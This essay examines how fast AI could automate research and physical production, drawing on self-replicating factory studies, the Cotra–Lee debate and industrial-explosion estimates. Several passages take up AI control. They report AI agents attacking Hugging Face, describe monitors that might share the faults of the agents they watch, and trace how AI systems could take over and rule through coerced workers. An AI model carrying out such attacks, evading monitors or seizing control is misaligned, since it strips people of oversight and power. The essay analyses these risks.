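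Chips for AI experiments seem to be scarce at OpenAI. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models under its safety rules, and the number of chips assigned to experiments on them fell by 59 percent in the following week. Researchers moved other work onto the spare chips almost at once, making up about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had more ideas than chips to test them on. A thousand AI researchers with more ideas would add to the backlog of experiments, although they might also choose better ones to run.

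The case for an intelligence explosion from software alone depends mainly on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, labor could substitute for computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding one helped little without adding the other. The second version seems closer to how the companies work now, because ideas that succeed on small models often fail on big ones, as the weak-supervision result did. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time.

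Training time also limits how quickly AI systems can build better successors. If a full training run takes four months, a discovery made in the first week may have to wait for the next run before it produces a better researcher, so this cycle can't repeat much more than three times a year. Companies can shorten the wait by training smaller models, updating existing ones or improving the agents' tools, none of which requires another full run. The delay would matter most in the later doublings, which would each take only weeks by the calculation above.

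METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips, experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report. Even if no bottleneck stops progress within a year, one could still prevent a thousandfold gain, which might require many more chips. Software research can't directly speed up the factories that make them.

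Human attention is already in short supply. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. At Anthropic, code review has become a bottleneck since engineers began producing much more code. A company can remove that bottleneck by reviewing less carefully or by letting AI do the reviewing, and competition gives it a reason to do both.

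### Who decides what gets built

Even fully automated research wouldn't by itself take authority away from people. AI systems could propose, run and evaluate every experiment while the company still decided whether to start a training run, how many chips to give it and whether to release the model. OpenAI used that authority this summer to pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist also called on the industry to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

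People's authority over AI gives them less control when they can't tell what they are approving. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. AI already does nearly all of the routine supervising at Anthropic, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. People set the rules and see the cases that the machines rank as most serious.

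This arrangement is reasonable if the monitors are reliable, since no company could employ enough people to read everything. It becomes risky if the monitors share the faults of the agents they watch. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. A model that influenced how its successor was trained could pass on a flaw without copying any files. The measurements of code, speed and task success don't show how likely this is.

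Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's managers could order a pause at any time, but the company expects a pause by one developer alone to accomplish much less, since a rival would take the lead.

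## What machines would need to sustain and reproduce themselves physically

AI systems that designed all their successors would still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. To do without those people, machines would need full closure, meaning that they supply everything they need themselves.

A system can have very high closure and still be unable to reproduce for long. Suppose a 100-ton robot factory can make 99 percent of its own mass but must import the last ton as computer chips. With ten tons of chips in store, it can build ten copies of itself before stopping. If the copies also build copies, the chips run out sooner. Going from one factory to 1,024 takes ten doublings and 1,023 tons of chips, and the next ten doublings take more than a million tons. The chips' suppliers can end the growth by withholding them, though the existing factories would keep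 running until their own chips wore out.

### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a self-reproducing factory for the Moon, which a NASA team designed in the summer of 1980. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed". Five robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor, and others would dig a ring-shaped mine around it. Chemical plants would separate the soil into its elements, casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts, and more robots would assemble the parts, all under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the seed would produce 100 tons of its own components every year.

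The team chose the 100 tons and the one year as trial values, then checked whether rough estimates for each subsystem were consistent with them. The estimates totaled 63 to 146 tons, with a power demand of 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. The team called its figures "only crude estimates". They show that the idea isn't absurd, but they are far from a plan that anyone could build.

The design had to achieve closure in matter, energy and information, meaning that the factory could make its parts, power itself and control its own work. For each, the team asked whether the factory could produce everything it needed, in large enough quantities and fast enough. Filling a gap usually means adding a machine, which has parts of its own. If each part on the list requires half a new part on average, a list of 1,000 parts grows by 500, then 250, and so on, and ends at 2,000. If each requires one or more, the list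 never ends. The list does end when people are included, since people and machines together make every machine in the world economy. Nobody on the team knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

The team did its most careful calculation on raw materials. For each element, it worked out how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of new machinery:

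R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts, which the team assumed to be 93 percent. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so machinery that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so machinery that was just 1 percent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. If everything else were plentiful, 4 kilograms of soil would supply nearly 99 percent of the materials, and the last 1 percent would require digging over 180 times as much soil.

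Designers can avoid some of this by choosing common materials, as the lunar factory did by using aluminium wire. The factory used only 18 elements and could get all its materials from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. A factory that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would have needed almost 3,000 kilograms. In both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms was enough to supply 90 percent of the materials.

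The team concluded that full closure, in which a system makes everything it needs, was possible in principle, but that settling for 90 to 95 percent and shipping the rest from Earth might be more economical. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent. Engineers called the imports "vitamin parts" because a system needs little of them but can't do without them. The main examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

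Closure in materials shows only that the soil contains the right elements. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that the factory must also make all the tools that make its parts. For modern chips, making those tools is much harder than finding silicon. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto chips, and one of today's most advanced models weighs more than the whole lunar seed factory.

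### Tracing one AI chip back to the ground

An AI processor for a data centre comes in a package that holds one or more processor chips and stacks of memory chips on a shared base. Machines place and bond these chips with great precision, but people load the materials, replace worn tools and work out why a batch has failed. The memory chips and processor chips usually come from different companies' factories.

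Chip factories, or fabs, are among the most automated workplaces in the world. A wafer, the disc of silicon from which a fab makes dozens of large chips, goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Carriers on ceiling rails move it between machines in a sealed box, and few people work on the floor. Yet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI processors, employs tens of thousands of people, many of whom service the machines or adjust the process when too many chips come out faulty.

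Chip factories print their finest patterns with lithography machines from one company, ASML in the Netherlands. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, which come from a large network of specialist suppliers. Technicians assemble the machine, take it apart for shipping and rebuild it in the customer's factory, where engineers keep it running. ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, so it has little reason to develop robots for this work. Companies mostly automate jobs they do thousands or millions of times, and the chip industry depends on many jobs that people do only rarely.

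Silicon for chips has to be extremely pure. Manufacturers refine it in chemical plants that are largely computer-controlled, melt it in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single large crystal. Much of the quartz for those crucibles comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024, and production resumed within weeks because people cleared the roads and restored the power. Chip factories also use special gases and light-sensitive coatings that only a few firms can make well.

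Some iron ore mines in Western Australia use driverless trucks and trains, which controllers monitor from a city more than a thousand kilometres away. Mechanics still repair the trucks, and crews maintain the tracks. The copper, tungsten and other metals in chips and chipmaking equipment come from many other mines, most of them less automated.

Computers balance the supply of electricity with demand from second to second, but people climb the poles and reconnect the lines after a storm. Workers wind the coils of the largest transformers mostly by hand, and a buyer may wait years for delivery.

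At almost every stage of the production chain, machines do most of the routine work, while people install and repair the machines and diagnose faults. Counting automated steps would therefore overstate how close the chain is to running without people. It might keep running for a while without operators, but it would soon stop if nobody repaired the machines.

### A test that leaves no humans

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, proposed a test in *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026). If every human suddenly died, could AI systems keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely? To pass, they would have to repair power plants and buildings, mine quartz, make chips and find substitutes when a resource ran short. They might also have to protect themselves against rare disasters such as a geomagnetic storm, which can knock out power grids.

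She proposed the test because people use "artificial general intelligence" so loosely that some say it already exists. Her test is harder to interpret loosely. It is also stricter than a test of ability, because machines that could run a power plant would still fail if people had never let them run one.

Cotra does not think this reluctance would last. She expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because automation would be faster and cheaper. These companies like new technology and face less regulation than businesses that serve the public directly. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over its work. She doubts that such obstacles would delay widespread use in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. On that basis, she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within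 five years and was more likely than not within ten. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, gave it a 2.5 percent chance by 2026.

The profit motive for automating most of the chain is strong, but it may weaken for the last few jobs. A fab that replaces 990 of its 1,000 workers saves a lot of money, while replacing the last ten saves little and may be the hardest part. NASA's team reached a similar conclusion about the last few percent of closure. But if the industry grew so fast that it couldn't find enough people for the remaining jobs, the shortage would limit how many fabs a company could open, and replacing the last ten workers could be worth far more than their wages.

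A later Planned Obsolescence post sets out milestones that come before and after full independence. Each is defined by what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it.

| Milestone | If all the people stopped working |
|---|---|
| None yet | Output falls to zero |
| Adequacy | Machines still produce something, perhaps very little |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the machines stopped |
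| Supremacy | Output rises |

Machines haven't reached adequacy in farming because they still can't farm without people, although tractors and harvesters have made farming enormously more productive. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner adds nothing.

Cotra applied these milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, the whole chain from mines to data centres. She guessed that research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that and supremacy within another year. She argued that the resulting systems could learn physical jobs from much less data, and that production would mainly require deploying AI widely and building enough robots. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she suggested that superhuman systems could use human labour to build robots and control the whole cycle of chip production within perhaps a year or two.

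That last step is the weakest part of her timetable. Faster learning would help a robot repair a pump, but somebody would still have to build the robot and deliver it. A year or two is also very short for an industry that often takes that long to build a single chip factory.

### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

Cotra and Lee debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026). Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

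Lee relied heavily on what he had seen of robots outside factories. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's simple wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't widespread. Lee wasn't sure exactly why, though he suspected low profit margins and the cost of keeping the robots reliable and repaired.

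Lee drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Waymo now has cars that work, but it will need years to build and license enough of them to replace most taxis. Lee expected that once a humanoid robot had every necessary ability, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce a hundred million or a billion affordable ones.

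The Starship example is weaker evidence about chip production than about food delivery. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a delivery robot saves a few dollars a trip, whereas AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee replied that automation might not make a fab run any faster, and that the real shortage might be of expertise. His Waymo example is better evidence, because the potential profit from self-driving cars was also huge and many capable people still spent years on the last 1 percent of the problem.

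Cotra thought humanoid robots were not very useful yet mainly because they had "bad brains" rather than bad bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. In mental work, she said, engineers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, and then a single kind of model learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She expected physical work to follow the same pattern with general-purpose robots.

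Lee replied that a human hand senses touch in great detail, can grip an egg without crushing it, and heals. Lee added that a robot isn't worth buying, however clever it is, if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. The two also discussed an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that today's sensors can even record the signals people use when they handle things. Collier mentioned the common answer that robots could use other sensors instead, as many self-driving cars use lasers and radar alongside cameras.

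Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee depends on how many robots would be enough. Cotra spoke of millions of bodies, and Lee of a hundred million or more. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, and none wore out, there would be a million after about seven years and a hundred million after about fourteen. So even if Lee accepted Cotra's view of robot brains, he could still expect the process to take much longer.

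They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people haven't written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI on this knowledge beforehand, because it would be profitable. She added that AI might become good enough at learning that it could start out doing the job badly and improve by trial and error.

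TSMC's first advanced fab in Arizona gives some support to both Lee and Cotra. The company delayed production there by a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The fab now makes advanced chips, so people can pass on the necessary skills within a few years. But this was easier than the case Lee described, because the experts were there to teach. Cotra's answer depends on AI systems working beside experts long before they have to manage alone, and companies have good reason to arrange that.

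Cotra mentioned one route that might avoid most of these problems. Superintelligent systems could direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out, but thought it might take decades. Bacteria show that small self-reproducing systems are possible, though nobody has designed one that could also make computers. This route is too speculative to put a date on, and it would need discoveries that nobody can yet describe.

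Lee's view of the last 1 percent of each job seems stronger than his view of the other 99 percent. He expects companies to use robots bolted to the floor, with a person nearby to bring parts and fix breakdowns, because this is cheaper than a humanoid robot that does everything. If companies automated 99 percent of each job and then produced a hundred times as much, they would need the same number of workers. But his argument assumes that general-purpose robots stay expensive or unreliable, and this assumption is the part most likely to fail if Cotra is right about robot brains.

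### Robots in 2026

By 1981, the Japanese company Fanuc was planning a plant where robots would make robots with only 100 supervisory staff (Freitas and Zachary, 1981). Fanuc expected to quadruple output within about five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. An earlier Japanese government study had forecast factories capable "of expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction".

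Robots have helped make Fanuc's robots for decades, and some factories run for long stretches with nobody inside. Neither has led to machines that reproduce on their own. These factories make a limited range of products from materials that others deliver. People still come in to maintain them, so the unattended stretches don't show that machines can do the repairs themselves.

Factories around the world install over half a million industrial robots a year. Most work in places that people have arranged to suit them, where the next part arrives in a known position. Humanoid robots are much rarer. Cotra put production at thousands or tens of thousands a year and agreed that they were not very useful yet. They can dance, which looks impressive but is easier for a robot than handling fragile or unfamiliar objects.

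Robot software is improving. In 2025, Google DeepMind released videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings, and Cotra expected them to get noticeably better at this within a couple of years. Videos are weak evidence of reliability, because they don't show how many attempts failed or how long the robot ran before breaking. Neither Cotra nor Lee gave a figure for how long a humanoid robot now works between repairs, though much of their argument depends on it.

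Machines can maintain themselves only if each one does more work between breakdowns than its repair takes, including making the spare parts. Suppose a robot works around the clock and breaks down once a week. If each repair takes 40 hours of another robot's time, the robots spend about a quarter of their labour on each other. If it takes 168 hours, they have no time left for anything else. A cheap robot that breaks often can therefore still be useful if other robots can fix it quickly. People now do nearly all robot repairs.

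*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, April 2026) treats a robot able to do most manual work as something that might arrive within a few years. It examines how quickly companies could make such robots, given the time it takes to build factories and the supply of components. Good software alone would not determine the pace, because each robot still has to be built in a factory.

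Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Cotra wanted to see measurements of progress in robot hands and a map of which jobs in the AI supply chain people still do. Such a map would be more useful than another demonstration of a dancing robot because it would show whether the number of remaining jobs is falling or the jobs are only becoming less visible.

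### Holding control while depending on people

Cotra guessed that the current AI population takes tens of millions of people to sustain. An AI system that understood this and wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, but that reason restrains only a system that plans to outlive people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little concern for whether their own runs continued, and a similar system might do enormous damage without planning for repairs to the power lines.

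AI systems' dependence on human workers would give people only weak protection against being ruled by them. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 British people governed about 300 million Indians, relying on Indian soldiers, clerks and railway workers. Those workers could have stopped the government if enough of them had acted together, but organizing was difficult and dangerous, and many had families to feed. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while they still needed people for important physical tasks.

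In one of her weaker milestones, AI systems would keep all the specialist knowledge and direct ordinary workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that this would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace people entirely, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. He also thought it would take tens of millions of workers, not a thousand, because the jobs are spread around the world. A mine in Chile that needs a person for only 1 percent of its work still needs someone nearby.

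Skilled workers are hard to replace, which gives them bargaining power. A worker who only follows instructions from an AI through an earpiece has less, because the AI can instruct someone else instead. An AI could therefore rule using workers who had never agreed to its rule and couldn't run the machines without it. The most delicate repairs might still need experts, because instructions can't replace practised manual skill.

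The fewer human workers machines need, the easier those workers would be to control. Tens of millions of people in dozens of countries would be hard to watch, and a strike in one essential trade could stop the rest. If machines needed only a few thousand workers, Cotra worries that an AI system might get by with a small group of people whom it had threatened or who had willingly joined it. She wants researchers to track the number of workers needed over time.

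People could also lose their leverage before machines could reproduce. Without human workers, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, but their chips could last for years. AI systems with their own solar farm, spare parts and enough robots to fit them could outlast a strike by the chip industry, even though they couldn't make new chips. During the strike, people could still cut the cables if they could reach them.

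## How fast an automated economy could multiply its machines

If machines could do all physical and mental work, including the installation and repair that people still do, new factories would not need workers. The number of machines would then depend on how quickly existing factories, mines and power stations could produce more factories, mines and power stations. Full automation may be decades away, but a few researchers have tried to estimate how fast growth would be once it arrived.

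### The first doubling of the robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. They guess that expert instructions would make each worker about twice as productive, that better management would make firms about three times as productive, and that the manual workforce might double as AI took over office jobs. Together, these would raise physical output roughly tenfold. In the second stage, autonomous factories run by robots make more robots and factories. In the third, very small machines (nanotechnology) build a wide range of things, and do so faster because small objects take less time to make.

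A reader on LessWrong doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since most of the world's workers already do manual jobs and many office workers might prefer unemployment benefits to factory work. The tenfold figure is therefore doubtful, but the later stages don't depend on it.

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doubling under full automation would take about a year. Their preferred method compares the value that a factory adds each year with the cost of its buildings and equipment. As a check, they worked out how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the best people do, might produce six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself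 in five months.

*The Industrial Explosion* explains why this estimate is too short. The $100,000 price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, which the owner expects to recover over perhaps ten years. If the robots doubled every year, the factories would have to double too, and each would have to pay for itself in one year instead of ten. Building a factory in weeks would also cost much more than building it in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, but having AI engineers and managers at no cost shortens it to about one year. Elsewhere, the paper gives a looser estimate of "on the order of a few years".

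A robot's payback time is an unreliable guide to its doubling time because it is calculated using today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. Robot production is also limited by the supply of motors and gears, however much money is spent, so a better estimate has to track the physical goods needed to build robots.

### How capital grows

The simplest calculation treats the whole economy as a stock of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) that produces output, some of which becomes new capital:

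growth rate = output per unit of capital × share reinvested − depreciation

Suppose an economy's capital is worth three years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If people reinvest 20 percent of output, capital grows by 0.2 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or about 1.7 percent a year, and doubles in around 42 years. This is close to how rich economies behave now. If they reinvest everything, capital grows by 1 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or 28 percent a year, and doubles in about two and a half years. If the economy also needs only half as much capital for the same output, capital grows by 62 percent a year and doubles in just over one year.

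Most of the acceleration therefore comes from reinvestment, which is low today because a country that put all its output into new factories would have nobody to work in them. If machines could do the work, the extra factories would be useful, and the reason to consume most of the output would be that people wanted to.

### Binder's estimates

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made a much more detailed version of this calculation in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, covering 398 American industries in 2017. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

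If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has three uses: materials for other industries, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. When every industry grows at the same rate g, this gives

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements it needs, and K the equipment it must have installed. John von Neumann, who designed the self-reproducing automaton, also worked out how to find the largest possible g. The one-line formula above is the same equation for an economy with a single industry.

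Each solution includes a mix of industries that can sustain it. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output and construction 20 percent, compared with 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States today. Such an economy builds no shops and few houses, so it needs much less capital for the same output.

The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds complications, first with today's working hours and then with every plant running round the clock except for necessary stops.

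| What the estimate includes | Today's hours | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour at a price | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to build and deliver | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

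"About a year" is thus a fair summary of what the machines could do, though an economy with human consumers would take closer to two or three years. Binder provides a rough check with a similar calculation for 18 OECD countries, including the United States. Excluding two countries with bad data, the average was 1.3 years with free labour.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that computers are about as efficient as a human brain, so robots and computing cost little in this model. He says that even a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't significantly affect growth. But in his own table, the increase lengthens the doubling time at today's working hours from 1.2 to 2.1 years, which is a significant slowdown even though growth remains very fast.

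### Starting from today's factories

All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how long the present American economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machines that make machines, would take to reach that mix. He keeps consumption at or above today's level and uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size.

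If new capital takes six months to come into use and people save half of output, energy production doubles in 4.3 years. The next doubling takes 2.3 years. With 30 percent savings and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Tearing down existing shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, because most buildings are in use and a house contains little that a factory needs.

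Even this timetable starts from a mature automated economy, in which investors redirect their money at once and robot builders are already experienced. Robots would also have to multiply from a small base. Denain and Rivière found that production of the various kinds of robot now doubles about every three years on average. (The six-year figure is for the total number of robots in existence, which grows more slowly.) They also found that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. They expect this limit to rise, but Binder's model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year, so gear makers would have to expand very quickly.

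### Construction, energy and minerals

A factory under construction produces nothing, and this delay matters more the faster the rest of the economy grows. Binder's main estimate assumes that buildings take an average of six months to become useful and equipment takes one month. If buildings took two years and equipment took six months, his round-the-clock doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which shows that six months is possible for a large plant, though most factories take one to two years. Binder's averages count materials from the day they arrive on site, so a factory finished in six months ties up its materials for only about three months on average.

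Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's recoverable oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An electric economy could keep growing, but more slowly. Before construction delays, the round-the-clock doubling time would be about 1.4 years with nuclear power and about 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because a reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

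A reader of Davidson and Hadshar raised a related limit. A solar panel takes time to collect as much energy as went into making it, so a factory that runs on solar power can't multiply much faster than its panels can replace that energy. Another reader replied that physics doesn't require this to take a year, since duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, doubles in days. That is a good answer about the far future, but it doesn't apply to factories that have to use today's panels.

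Minerals seem less likely to stop growth within the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even expensive ore adds little to total costs. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc required ten times as much equipment, Binder's estimated growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

Copper would become harder to extract as the economy grew. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5 percent copper. In an economy ten times as large, they would be digging ore that is about 0.15 percent copper. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Tenfold growth takes just over three doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would approach this threshold within four years. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

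### The slowest input

Economists have a more general reason to expect a slowdown. In a model by Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so even if machines produce an infinite amount of some things, the remaining tasks, which they call "weak links", keep total output finite. For example, a car factory with unlimited engines is still limited by its supply of tyres.

Binder replies that a weak link limits the size of the economy but need not slow its early growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers machines had replaced could all move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, it would reach this ceiling in a little over four years. Binder thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task by then.

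The arithmetic is right if people can switch to the tasks that machines still can't do. A former accountant could probably learn to load trucks, but not to service a lithography machine soon enough to help, and the tasks that are hardest to automate may well need rare skills. If only the people who already did such a task could do it, and nobody found a way to do without it, the economy couldn't even double, let alone grow 20-fold.

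Restrepo, an economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential to growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. In his model, AI can do all the relevant work, so computers eventually take over every bottleneck, and growth then follows the supply of computing power. People might keep some supplementary jobs, but these would not limit growth. His result differs from Jones and Tonetti's largely because he assumes that machines can do all essential work.

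*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined a dozen arguments for and against very fast growth to try to establish what rates each would permit or rule out. Many objections about bottlenecks did not quantify the limit. This is a weakness because a ceiling at twice today's output would have very different consequences from one at a thousand times today's output.

Advanced chips are the most plausible bottleneck. One LessWrong commenter thought they might hold growth back by the fourth doubling, perhaps even the first, because chipmaking is so complex and its equipment takes so long to arrive. Binder, who posts there as djbinder, answered that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip factories than it would use right away. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that his tables might not show a bottleneck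 within a larger industry.

A table of 398 industries can show how much chipmakers spend on equipment, but not that they all depend on ASML. An input such as robot gears can be a tiny share of costs and still be very hard to expand. Another commenter suggested that factories could make older, simpler chips in much larger numbers, which might keep growth going with less efficient computers. But Binder accepts that if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing power as he assumes, the cost could slow growth considerably until they became more efficient.

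### Buyers and regulators

An economy that doubles every year also needs buyers for its output. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who would buy the extra output if most people lost their wages, and whether firms that expected weak sales would keep investing. If firms stopped investing, output could fall even though the machines were able to produce much more.

While an automated economy is growing at full speed, the main customers for steel and machine tools are firms building more factories. But those firms have to expect a profit eventually. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough unmet need for three or four doublings, provided people have the money to buy things.

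After that, it gets harder to say what the growth would be for. A reader of Binder's posts asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that rival states could use any amount of output for weapons, or that rulers could use it to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first reader objected that this was no longer normal economic growth continuing, which seems right. Growing at the maximum rate for decades requires somebody, human or machine, who wants growth much more than comfort.

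Governments could also forbid the build-out. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because a country that banned the robots would soon fall far behind one that didn't. He thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but he underestimates the power a few governments now have over the supply of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. If the United States and China agreed to delay other countries, they could probably do so for years, though each would be tempted to break the agreement.

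Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair description of what input-output tables can show. Binder himself writes that economists who predict slow growth may be right if, as they expect, full automation doesn't happen. He makes a strong case against those who accept full automation but still expect growth of a few percent a year.

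### Doublings in days or weeks

Some estimates put the doubling time well below a year. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates four to eight months by assuming production methods suited to cheap robot labour. Firms would no longer need offices, and they could use less durable machines, because building a machine to last thirty years has little benefit when the economy doubles every year.

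Firms could also go back to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each ton of steel, which makes it the better choice when workers are cheap and machinery is scarce. Binder found that the fastest the American economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. He is confident about the savings on offices but less so about most of the others. For example, his estimate of how far firms would replace machinery with labour is based on small changes in wages, not a collapse in the cost of labour.

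Claims about doublings in days or weeks rest on technology that nobody has built. Because costs in other industries fall as production grows, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number. They estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion robots, over 12,000 for each person alive, if 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet powered them and each used as little energy as a human body.

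Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so reaching that number would take about 30 doublings. If the first doubling took a year and the time per doubling halved after every third one, all 30 would take about six years, and the last would take less than a day. With their most optimistic figure, the last would take less than a second. No factory could do that, so the trend must break down at some point, but the data don't show where. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that they left out factories and infrastructure, which might improve more slowly than the robots.

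The paper also uses evidence from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so physics allows a creature with a brain to reproduce that fast. The paper first presented this as an upper limit on the speed of robots. A reader objected that evolution rarely finds the best design, and Davidson conceded that "upper bound" was wrong. He added that the true limit could also be slower, because fruit flies may not be able to rebuild an economy. They can't make microchips, and they live on food that other organisms have made.

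In January 2026, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, again discussed a case for weekly doublings. An engineer commenting on Binder's work suggested a more familiar route, using miniature machines that would later build full-sized ones. He calculated that the miniature machines could double in number in about five weeks if most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size. But he noted that ovens and electric motors don't scale this way.

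Construction time is the clearest obstacle to any of these figures. If a factory took three months to build, an economy that doubled every week would have grown about 8,000-fold before the factory made anything. Weekly doubling is therefore impossible unless nearly everything it depends on, including power plants and chip factories, can be built in days. The annual estimate doesn't have this problem. It makes the large assumption of full automation, but otherwise relies mostly on measurements of existing industries.

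### Who would direct the growth

These equations have no term for who controls the robots, so a fleet would double in the same time whether it obeyed shareholders, an elected government, a dictator or an AI system no longer under human control.

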